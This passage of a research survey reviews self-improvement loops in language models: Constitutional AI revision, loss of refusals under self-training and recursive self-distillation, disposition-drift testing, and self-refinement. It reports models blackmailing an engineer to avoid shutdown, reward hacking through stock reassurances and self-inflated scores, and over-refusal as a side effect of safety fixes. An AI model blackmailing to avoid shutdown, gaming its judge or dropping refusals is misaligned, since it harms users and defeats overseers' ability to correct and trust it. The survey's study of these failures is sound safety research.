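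The original model was badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 96.3%. A further increase would have been hard to detect, so the researchers first chose a temperature that matched the model's confidence to its accuracy. After five rounds, at the same temperature, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.711 to 0.704, but accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

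The remedies affected the two aspects differently. The table gives averages of three runs.

| After five rounds | Confidence minus accuracy (points) | AUROC | Accuracy, most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | +4.9 | 0.704 | 80.0% |
| One pass over each answer | −1.7 | 0.727 | 84.4% |
| Ignoring tokens already above 90% | −1.9 | 0.714 | 83.1% |
| Bonus for entropy | 0.0 | 0.715 | 83.1% |
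| Focal loss | −13.2 | 0.742 | 90.8% |
| Two exact samples per question | −6.9 | 0.742 | 88.3% |
| Half the answers from the dataset | −19.0 | 0.720 | 88.1% |

The first three remedies kept the level of confidence about right but didn't clearly improve AUROC. Training on two samples per question improved AUROC but left the model underconfident, as did focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts well. Replacing half of the model's answers with the dataset's reference answers, the kind of mixing recommended in the model-collapse literature, made the model more underconfident than any other remedy did.

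Filtering by confidence worsened the model's calibration. After training on the half of its answers it was most confident about, the model's confidence was 4.6 points above its accuracy. After training on a random half, it was 0.3 points below. This was a single run, but it is what the sampling argument predicts, because the filter favours answers the model already finds likely. Song's perplexity rule selects programs in much the same way.

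An underconfident model is fairly easy to correct. Without using the correct answers, Sumit and colleagues chose a new temperature in each round so that the model's average entropy on the test questions matched that of the calibrated original model. For focal loss, this cut the calibration error (the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy) from 0.147 to 0.094, compared with 0.091 for a temperature chosen using the correct answers. After the adjustment, AUROC was 0.750, compared with 0.699 for the standard loop, so the combination gave both reasonable confidence and better discrimination. With only three runs, the researchers couldn't tell whether the better discrimination came from focal loss itself or from its weaker training signal.

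## Critique and revision under a written constitution

Song's code models could only keep or discard the programs they had written. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model rewrite its answers to follow a short list of written principles, called a constitution, and then trained it on the rewritten answers. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers, though they still used human labels for helpfulness.

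### One pass through the method

The starting point was an assistant trained on human feedback to be helpful, but not to avoid harm. The largest version had 52 billion weights. Bai and colleagues gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, about a quarter of them written by people and the rest by a language model. Each prompt went through the same steps:

1. The assistant answers the prompt.
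2. A program picks one of 16 principles at random, and the assistant criticizes its answer under that principle.
3. The assistant rewrites the answer in light of the criticism.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with a new random principle each time, until there are four revisions.

In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The assistant then critiques its own answer, noting that hacking the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and revises the answer to advise against it.

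The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four steps, mixed with the helpful assistant's answers to 135,296 other prompts. As in STaR, training started from an earlier model, not the one that generated the data.

The second stage used reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate pretrained language model, given both answers and a principle, chose the less harmful one. Its choices and human comparisons of helpfulness were used to train a preference model, which scores single answers. Reinforcement learning then trained the fine-tuned model to write answers that scored highly.

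Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because Bai and colleagues told them to prefer answers that explain an objection over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion.

### Four revisions, one cycle

Bai and colleagues measured the effect of repeated revision by scoring the answers with preference models trained only on human feedback. The harmlessness score rose with each of the four revisions, while the helpfulness score fell. A score combining the two also rose. They warn that such scores become less reliable at high values. When they read the answers, they found that the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content and later ones changed little.

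Their example of a user who asks how to steal from a grocery store shows that further revision can remove useful content once the real faults are gone. The first revision replaces the shoplifting tips with a warning and a suggestion to try food banks. In the second critique, the assistant calls this answer perfect, then repeats it almost word for word. In the fourth, it says that mentioning illegality may be too intense for young children, although the user never mentioned children, and the final revision no longer says that theft is illegal.

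Small models wrote better revisions if they first wrote a critique, but large models did almost as well when told to revise directly, and many of the large model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated. Using more principles didn't raise the harmlessness score. Most of the improvement in large models therefore probably came from the instruction to remove harmful content. Many of the 16 principles repeat much the same instruction, which would explain why later revisions added little.

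Only the revision step was repeated. An unchanged model wrote all four revisions, so they are closer to self-refinement without training than to the rounds of a self-improvement loop. Fine-tuning happened once, the preference model stayed fixed during reinforcement learning, and the finished assistant didn't write and revise answers for a second cycle. In earlier work, Bai and colleagues found that it helped to update the preference model with new human feedback as the assistant changed. They suggest doing the same with AI feedback, but left this to future work.

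### Stock phrases and harsh reactions

Too much reinforcement learning made the assistant worse even in a single cycle. It reacted too harshly to harmful requests and added stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its answers to them. Bai and colleagues regard this as optimizing a proxy too far, which is a form of reward hacking.

A fixed preference model makes the assistant more likely to add a kind sentence to every answer. The preference model was trained on pairs of answers written before reinforcement learning began, and the better answer in those pairs may often have been the one with a kind sentence. If the preference model scores the sentence itself highly, the assistant can raise its score on every prompt by adding one. The preference model isn't trained on the resulting answers, so it can't correct the mistake.

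Several changes seemed to help, though the researchers judged this by reading answers rather than by a controlled measurement. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers and softened the labels. When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, it was almost certain of its choice, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

The effect of this limit follows from how a preference model usually learns. If it gives two answers the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, and the label says that A is better with probability $p$, training pushes the scores towards

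$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A label of 99% for A over B corresponds to a reward difference of 4.6, and a label of 60% to a difference of 0.41. Under the ideal update with a KL penalty of weight 1, the first multiplies the odds of A over B by 99 and the second by only 1.5. Limiting the labels therefore means that each comparison changes the model much less, but it also treats clear and marginal cases alike.

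### How a flaw in the revisions spreads

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the method with Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model. Zhang first taught it to follow instructions, then had it criticize and revise its answers to harmful questions, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 of the resulting conversations. In the second stage, GPT-4o, an outside model, chose between pairs of the model's answers, and Zhang used DPO to train the model on 5,000 of these choices. The cycle again ran once.

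| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 71% | 42% |
| Conversation score, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| Conversation score, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| Conversation score, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The attack success rate fell by 29 percentage points, or about 41%, and the score on MT-Bench, which Zhang uses to measure helpfulness, fell by 9.8%. Zhang attributes the lower score to refusals of toxic questions. But MT-Bench is a general test of conversation, and most of the loss came in the second turn, so another problem may have contributed. The final model sometimes repeated its closing sentences over and over, thanking the user for using the chatbot and wishing them a great day.

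Zhang traced the repetition to the training data, where many revisions ended in strings of repeated emojis. The critiques covered harm, and a string of emojis is harmless, so the emojis stayed in the revisions. Fine-tuning then taught the model to write them. The model seems to have learned more broadly to repeat whatever comes at the end of an answer.

A habit like this can get out of hand quickly. Suppose that after each closing sentence, the model writes another with probability $q$. The expected number of extra sentences is

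$$\frac{q}{1-q}$$

which is 1 when $q$ is 0.5, 9 when it is 0.9 and 99 when it is 0.99. With the top-p sampling in Sumit's experiment, a model whose next token is at least 95% likely to continue the repetition will always continue it.

The diagnosis is plausible, but Zhang didn't retrain the model on cleaned revisions to confirm it. Zhang also concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, because Bai's 52-billion-parameter model didn't have this problem. But the two experiments also used different data and training methods, so comparing them can't establish that model size made the difference.

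If the cycle were repeated, a harmless-looking flaw could build up. Suppose that 5% of clean answers pick up the flaw in each round, the critique never removes it, and each new model reproduces it as often as it appears in the training data. After five rounds, 23% of answers have it. If revision instead removes the flaw from half the affected answers each time, the share levels off below 10%. Restarting training from the original model wouldn't help, because the flaw is in the data.

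### Few experiments with repeated rounds

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that runs the full constitutional cycle for several rounds with the model as its own judge. In the closest work, models write new principles but rely on outside help to decide which principles or answers are good.

In *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2025) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion weights for four rounds. The model answered a prompt, then saw a reference answer and proposed principles, such as directness, that would bring its own answer closer to the reference. It then revised its answer using each principle, without seeing the reference. The researchers kept the revision whose wording overlapped most with the reference, provided it was closer than the first answer, and trained the model to produce both the principle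 and the revision. For comparison, they also trained models on the revisions alone. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| | Start | Revisions only, round 4 | Principles and revisions, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.9% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 30.2% | 35.6% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.4% | 37.8% | 40.2% |

Gains levelled off early here too. The average gain over the starting models fell from 9.2 points after round three to 8.2 after round four. Qwen was still improving, but the other two models had stalled or got worse. In a version that merged similar principles, the list of principles had shrunk to about half its first-round size by round four. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were settling on a stable set. It could also be a loss of variety like those in other loops, and the win rates don't show which. The reference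 answers gave the loop an outside standard throughout. The researchers also recommend that people check each round's principles for harmful ones.

*IterAlign* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, gave more of the work to stronger models. In each round, GPT-3.5 identified a model's bad answers to hostile prompts, and GPT-4 wrote new principles to address them. The model revised its answers under these principles and trained on the revisions. Harmlessness improved by up to 13.5%. When the researchers had the revised answers checked again, the judge found no bad ones to filter out.

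Newer proposals also keep some fixed point outside the model's control. *SecureCAI* (2026), a method for cybersecurity assistants, has a model draft new principles from observed failures, but tests them on held-out attacks before adopting them. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to criticize and revise its drafts under many different constitutions, using a frozen copy of the model as a fixed reference. *Living constitutions* (2026) treats amending a constitution as a matter for public participation and discusses which changes should need a higher threshold of approval.

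Anthropic's practice includes a loose version of the loop. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its contributors, and the document in turn shapes Claude's training. However, people led the writing, and this is not an experiment that measures change between rounds.

### Which training on principles carried over

Constitutional training has also changed since 2022. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why some Claude models behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it chose the harmful option in three such tests.

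| Training data | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, answered without taking the harmful option (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with reasoning about ethics (about 30 million tokens) | 3% |
| The same kind of data (85 million tokens) | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without the final rewrite | 19% |

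The researchers got the reasoning about ethics by adding an instruction when the model wrote its answers and removing that instruction before training, which is a form of self-distillation. For the advice data, Claude drafted a reply to the user, then reviewed the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit that section better. Without the rewrite, the training had almost no effect. A single revision was enough, perhaps because Claude used a detailed passage chosen for the case, whereas Bai's assistant used one short principle drawn at random.

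The advice data also generalised better. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests improved the test results but not the results of separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of behaviour. The model trained on advice did best on the overall measure of misaligned behaviour in such an audit, even though in its training data it only advised users who faced dilemmas.

Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI characters behaving well also helped, and in one experiment it cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through a later phase of reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they don't fully understand why these methods work, and that the methods wouldn't necessarily stop a model from learning to hack rewards if its training encouraged that.

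OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, whether the model had read about aligned or misaligned AI made little difference. The model and documents differed from Anthropic's, so the findings don't contradict each other, but Anthropic's success may depend on details of the training. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that researchers increasingly need interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

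Repeating the constitutional cycle could therefore appear to succeed while improving the model very little. If each round trains and tests on the same kind of situation, scores can rise, as they did for the dilemmas, without any improvement in other situations. Researchers would need to test every round on situations unlike those in the training data. They would also need to measure helpfulness separately, since principles about harm don't maintain it.

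A second round of revision may not have the same effect as the first. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different specifications of how a model should behave, then gave both identical fine-tuning. The models came to hold different values. What a model learns from a set of revisions thus depends partly on its earlier training, which changes with each round in a loop that keeps training the latest model.

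## Loss of refusals during self-training

Bai's and Zhang's experiments were meant to make models safer. Most self-improvement loops are meant to improve other things, such as mathematics or programming. Three studies tested whether models still refused harmful requests after self-training with a harmless aim. In all three, the models answered such requests more often than before.

### Self-play on programming tasks

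Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested four Qwen2.5 models before and after training with Absolute Zero, in which a model writes programming tasks, solves them and learns from running the code. HarmBench and SALAD-Bench are collections of harmful requests, and the table gives the share of responses to them that a judge model considered safe. The last column gives the share of 160 requests for malicious code that the model refused, measured only for the two coding models.

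| | HarmBench, safe | SALAD-Bench, safe | Malicious code, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

The same training made the models much more capable. Coder-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, for example, rose from 54.0% to 72.6%. Shao and colleagues tested safety every ten steps during a 200-step run and found that it declined gradually.

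The safe rate may count answers that are too clumsy to be useful as well as refusals, so part of the fall could reflect greater competence at harmful tasks. The last column avoids this problem by counting only clear refusals, and the coding models lost nearly all of theirs.

The cause isn't obvious from the training data. Shao and colleagues found nothing explicitly harmful in the problems and solutions the model had written. They then used ordinary fine-tuning to train the original model on all the problems that Coder-7B had solved correctly during self-play. Its safe rate on HarmBench fell by 18 points, from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with a fall of seven points after self-play. The researchers suspect that the pressure to perform well on the task caused the decline. They don't report whether the two runs involved similar amounts of training, so the fine-tuned model may simply have changed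 more from the original.

Additional safety training reversed some of the decline. DPO on 1,000 pairs from a safety dataset raised the safe rate of the self-trained Qwen2.5-7B from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original model's 64.0%.

Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on tasks that get harder as it improves. In 140 risky situations, it completed an unsafe action 39.5% of the time before training and 55.3% afterwards. It also carried out some harmful instructions that it had refused before training. Unsafe actions became much more common on phishing websites but less common in tests involving CAPTCHAs.

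### Anchoring the features behind refusal

The models trained with Absolute Zero had fairly low safe rates before that training. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, instead started with three assistant models that refused nearly every harmful request. They trained each for 500 steps with Absolute Zero and, separately, with EVOL-RL, a method based on GRPO that improves mathematical reasoning. They then measured refusals on 520 harmful requests.

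Under EVOL-RL, the refusal rate fell from 99.0% to 69.9% for Qwen3-4B, from 98.7% to 75.4% for Gemma-2-2B and from 96.2% to 72.1% for Llama-3.2-1B. Absolute Zero had a similar effect. The models lost 15 to 20 points within the first 200 steps, and the rates then appeared to settle at 70–75%. Gemma-2-2B's rate was still falling, though more slowly, and reached 61.2% when Liu and colleagues continued training it for 5,000 steps.

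Their remedy holds part of the model's internal activity in place. It uses transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express the activity in each layer as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. If $f$ is the activity of a feature, its contribution to a refusal is approximately

$$f \cdot \frac{\partial \log P(\text{refusal})}{\partial f}$$

The researchers selected the 1.2% to 1.8% of features that contributed strongly across three sets of harmful prompts. When they switched these features off in Llama, its refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 48.7%. Changing the same number of random features moved the rate by no more than about eight percentage points. During self-training, the researchers then penalized changes from the selected features' original activity but let the other features change freely.

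With the penalty, all three models still refused more than 95% of harmful requests, and they improved at their tasks about as much as without it. After 5,000 steps, Gemma-2-2B refused 95.8% of harmful requests and averaged 45.4% on the capability tests, compared with 45.8% on those tests without the penalty. Liu and colleagues also tried using a separate reward model to reward safe answers. This slowed the loss of refusals but reduced the gains in capability.

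The penalty's main drawback was that the model refused more ordinary requests. The paper reports only that it refused fewer than 18% of 1,000 harmless requests, so it may still have refused about one in six. A stronger penalty sharply increased these refusals and slightly reduced capability. The paper gives the penalty's weight as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. The higher value seems more likely, because a weight of 0.5 reportedly kept refusals of harmful requests at only about 90%.

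Liu and colleagues prove that if the penalty term stays below $\varepsilon$, the average probability of refusing changes by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The proof assumes that refusal depends mainly on the selected features. This holds only partly for Llama, which still refused almost half of the harmful requests with those features switched off. The method also selects the features only once and assumes that they remain responsible for refusal throughout training. *SafeEvo* (2026) found that the features supporting refusal in Llama-3-8B gradually changed during safety training, which casts some doubt on this assumption.

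### When the updated model teaches the next round

In those loops, the model practised a useful skill. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found a larger effect when models trained on answers that were safe at first (*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*).

Self-distillation uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets a prompt and a cue, which can be an instruction or feedback, while the student gets only the prompt. The loss is the sum, over every token of an answer, of the KL divergence between the model's probabilities with the cue and without it. Training reduces this loss by moving the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the model learns to behave without the cue as it would have behaved with it. Kutasov and colleagues used the same idea when they removed an instruction from their training data.

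In recursive self-distillation, the updated model becomes the teacher for the next round. Abdel Sadek and colleagues updated the model after every answer, so both the teacher and the answers kept changing. In one version the model wrote the training answers with the cue in view, and in the other without it.

The main runs used 20 harmful prompts that the original models had all refused or answered safely. The cues were short, harmless phrases. The models were then tested on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other harmful requests. When the model wrote its training answers with the cue present, compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B. When it wrote them without the cue, compliance in tests with the same phrase reached 47% to 57%. Scores on GSM8K and an instruction-following test didn't fall, so a developer who tested only capability would have missed the change.

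The effect also appeared when the fixed cue was replaced by another language model, which played a friendly user and had instructions to accept refusals. Qwen3's compliance rose from 31% to as much as 64%. In one version, the simulated user praised every answer, including the refusals at first and any unsafe answers that appeared later.

The result depends on the prompts and the cue. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not have this effect, although a specially selected set did. When 15 of the 20 prompts were random harmless ones and the rest were harmful, compliance still rose to between 72% and 90% in three of four experiments, but fell from 31% to 14% in the fourth. A control cue that told the model not to help did not raise compliance.

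The headline figures also show the effect near its strongest, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest combined score on two safety tests, measured on a subset of the questions. They excluded checkpoints that produced broken text more than 5% of the time, since training for long enough makes the model repeat itself or write nonsense. A developer who stopped training at another point could see a smaller change.

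Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 32 billion weights, and the increase in compliance grew steadily with size. The smallest model became slightly less compliant, while the largest model's compliance rose by 64 points. They suggest that a cue shifts a larger model's probabilities more, which gives the student more to learn. Smaller models were also more compliant before training, so their compliance had less room to rise, and sensitivity to the cue doesn't explain the whole trend.

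### Separating drift from noise

Two tests of an unchanged model can give different refusal rates because the model's answers vary and the judge makes mistakes. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) developed a way to estimate how large a difference must be to indicate that the model has changed. Kaplan uses "disposition" to mean a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting being shut down.

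The first step is a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. The self-interest questions test whether the model would decline extra resources or influence that it doesn't need. Across 40 model configurations, the two sets of answers to these questions typically differed by about three points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in two of the 40, which is the number expected by chance.

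Kaplan then produced drift of known strength by fine-tuning models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers. Kaplan also trained a comparison model on correct answers to the same questions, which separates the effect of harmful answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Shao and Liu compared their trained models with the originals, so their main results combine the effects of self-training with those of further training in general.

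The smallest drift that a test will detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is

$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{standard error} = 2.8 \times \text{standard error}$$

Halving the smallest change in refusal rate that a test can detect takes four times as many questions. Paraphrases of one question don't count as separate questions, because a model tends to answer them alike. Kaplan's refusal test had only 35 questions, so the smallest change it could detect was between 11 and 23 points.

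The same formula gives a rough check on the earlier studies. HarmBench has 400 requests, so its detection threshold is about nine points near a safe rate of 70%, if the two sets of answers are independent. Coder-7B's fall of seven points is below that threshold. SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 requests and a threshold of about one point, and the same model's safe rate fell by more than nine points on it. Liu's 520 requests were enough to detect a fall of about six points, far less than the 23 to 29 points observed. Sampling noise therefore can't explain the main results, though this check doesn't account for differences between repeated training runs.

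An accurate test can still miss drift if the model reasons before answering. Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on and off. The table shows the change in aligned answers about self-interest, compared with the model trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
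| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

In a separate experiment with the 75% version, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from 21 points to five. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the model didn't appear to be concealing bad intentions. Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning may have mainly changed how the model responds when it answers directly. A developer who tests a self-trained model only with reasoning on could therefore miss a change that appears when a user turns reasoning off.

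### Does repetition matter?

Models may lose refusals because safety training is shallow and almost any further training can overwrite it. The fine-tuning experiment by Shao and colleagues supports this, since fine-tuning on solved programming problems did more damage than the loop that had produced them. Kaplan found a similar effect without self-training. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice cut refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points in Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning off. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons, and the Llama result is close to the limit of what the test can detect. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that harmless training in reasoning made models more compliant, and that a small amount of safety training largely prevented this.

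Abdel Sadek and colleagues have the best evidence that repetition matters. They fine-tuned the original models on the safe answers that the first teacher had written, and compliance fell slightly. They also ran self-distillation with a frozen teacher, and compliance did not rise. It rose only when the updated model became the next teacher.

A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model starts its answer with a refusal 99% of the time, and the cue reduces the odds of a refusal by 30%. If the student copies the teacher exactly, its refusal rate after one round is 98.6%. The rate stays there if the teacher is frozen. If each student becomes the next teacher and the cue has the same effect each time, the rate falls to 74% after ten rounds and 7% after twenty.

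The measurements partly fit this account. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that the trained model differed from the original mostly in the first few tokens of its answers, where earlier research found much of the effect of safety training. A model that no longer opens with an apology may go on to answer the request. But the calculation assumes that the cue makes refusals less likely from the start, and when the researchers gave the original models the cues, compliance stayed about the same or fell. Repetition can explain how a small shift grows, but not why it grows towards compliance. The researchers regard their explanation as only a first hypothesis.

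The frozen-teacher result also doesn't show that repetition caused the losses in the other two studies. In Abdel Sadek's control runs, the models trained on refusals, which should strengthen refusing. In the loops that Shao and Liu tested, the models trained on mathematics or code, which did nothing to reinforce refusals. The simpler explanation for those losses is that the new training overwrote the models' tendency to refuse. To test whether repetition added to the damage, researchers would have to compare a loop with a single training run of the same length on similar material.

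Overwritten weights can't be the only cause of unsafe behaviour in self-improving systems. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents became more likely to carry out harmful requests after 100 steps of refining their written skills on harmless tasks. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that putting examples of refusals back into agents' experience reduced unsafe behaviour but made them refuse too much. The penalty that Liu and colleagues used had a similar effect.

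### Refusals and other values

A refusal rate measures only a small part of what a model values, and it doesn't show how much harm the answers could do. After recursive self-distillation on the selected harmless prompts, Qwen3 14B complied with 83% of the requests on SORRY-Bench but scored 24% on StrongREJECT, which rates how harmful an answer is. The two tests use different requests and judges, but a model can evidently stop refusing without becoming equally useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

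Refusals can also change while other dispositions stay the same. In Kaplan's experiments, training on correct medical advice reduced refusals but did not make either model more self-interested. Combining several dispositions into one score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B entirely on harmful advice and tested seven dispositions. The overall rate of aligned answers fell by 2.6 points, within the noise, but the rate on self-interest questions fell by about 18 points. None of the three self-training studies measured self-interest or acceptance of human oversight in this way, and refusal tests don't cover the values a model states, for instance in a prompt it writes for itself.

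## Loops that change only the text

Some self-improvement loops keep the model's weights fixed and rewrite only an answer or the model's instructions in each round. Bai's assistant, for example, revised an answer four times under written principles. Because the model doesn't change, researchers can use these loops to see which problems come from repeated judging alone.

### Repeated self-criticism

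In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, criticize it and rewrite it. The model repeated this up to four times, with all its earlier drafts and criticisms in view. They tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks. Results improved by about 20 percentage points on average, although this figure combines success rates with the share of head-to-head comparisons won.

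The table shows scores on three of the tasks, averaged over the models.

| | First draft | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making programs faster | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Fitting up to 30 given concepts into a sentence | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

The first two passes account for 76% to 87% of each total gain. The last task gained the most, probably because a model can find a missing concept by rereading its sentence. On school mathematics problems, no model gained more than 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its solutions was that everything looked good. Gains on these problems exceeded five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

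Madaan and colleagues also read 35 cases from programming and mathematics in which refinement had failed. In 94% of them, the criticism either located the error wrongly or suggested an unsuitable fix. In the other 6%, the model failed to carry out good advice.

### Overrated revisions

A year later, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured in *Pride and Prejudice* how far models overrate their own revisions. They ran six models through ten passes of revision on translation, mathematics and a task like the one with the given concepts. In the translation task, the model listed the errors in its translation. Each minor error lowered the score by one point and each major error by five, to a minimum of −25. A graduate student scored 50 Yoruba-to-English translations by the same rules, before and after the ten passes.

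| | Model's own score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.9 → −0.5 | −15.0 → −15.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | −2.6 → 0.0 | −22.2 → −21.9 |
| Gemini | −8.9 → −0.7 | −17.3 → −18.3 |

By the end, GPT-4 found about one minor error in every two translations, while the student found the equivalent of three major errors in each. This comparison relies on only one annotator, but an automatic measure that compares translations with a reference also showed no improvement.

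One of the sentences was about mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 first wrote that four rats without diabetes had developed it, which reverses the meaning, and gave this translation a score of −11. Two revisions later, the translation still said that non-diabetic rats had developed diabetes, but GPT-4 gave it a perfect score. The student gave both versions −11.

The loop's design contributes to the inflation. A revision replaced the previous version only if the model scored it higher, so the recorded score could never fall, even if the scores were random. The models also seem to overrate text in their own style. When they paraphrased another system's translations, quality fell, but they overrated the paraphrases more than the originals. Measures of fluency and understandability did rise over the passes, so someone who didn't know Yoruba could easily have mistaken the better English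 for a better translation.

The models could correct mistakes once another model had pointed them out. Xu and colleagues replaced the self-criticism with feedback from a separate model that had seen the reference translation. This feedback gave the place, type and severity of each error but not the correction. All three models then improved steadily, and the student's score for the sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions. Size also helped, as the self-bias of the largest Llama 2 model levelled off after the fifth pass while that of the two smaller ones kept growing.

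### When the judge and the author share a history

Reward hacking can occur without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model rewrite 23 human-written college application essays five times each, in response to its own feedback and scores. Human raters with a background in the humanities scored the results by the same written criteria. Three people rated each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same series of rewrites.

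With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. People and the judge agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving. Human scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one rewrite or dropped later. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was smaller with GPT-4, and people rated its later essays more highly than its earlier ones.

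Pan and colleagues also gave the essays to a second copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one version at a time without the earlier exchange. Its scores stayed close to the human scores. The inflation therefore came from the shared history, not simply from using a language model as the judge.

They then varied how many earlier rounds they included in the author's and the judge's context. The judge's scores diverged from the human scores when both contexts included one earlier round, and diverged further when both included three. When one context included one round and the other included three, the difference between the judge's scores and the human scores was not statistically significant. This counts against the explanation that a judge with access to earlier rounds treats any revision as an improvement, since the judge had at least one earlier round in every case. Pan and colleagues suggest that two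 copies of a model with the same context make the same errors in interpreting the criteria. With 23 essays per condition, the test could have missed a moderate effect, but leaving earlier rounds out of the judge's context is an easy precaution.

The edits can also get smaller over successive rounds. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) ran ten rounds of self-criticism on three small models from 2024. The share of the text that changed per round fell from 0.19 at the start to 0.09 by rounds six and seven, and accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed flat or declined slightly. A single outside check in the third round made the next edits 28% larger than those before it, though larger edits aren't necessarily better.

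Lu's tests of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 suggested that reasoning models may gain even less from extra passes, because they already check their work before answering. More evidence on models from late 2025 and 2026 comes from loops that rewrite instructions instead of answers.

### Models that write their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models write their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation begins. Each model started with an empty prompt. In each round, it drafted a new prompt, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted it, rejected it or declared the process finished. The task instructions either set no goal, asked the model to make itself happier, or asked for a better version of itself without defining "better". Each model ran three times under each of these conditions, for a total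 of 54 runs, normally limited to 20 rounds each.

| | Runs declared finished | Average final round | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 | 3.6% |

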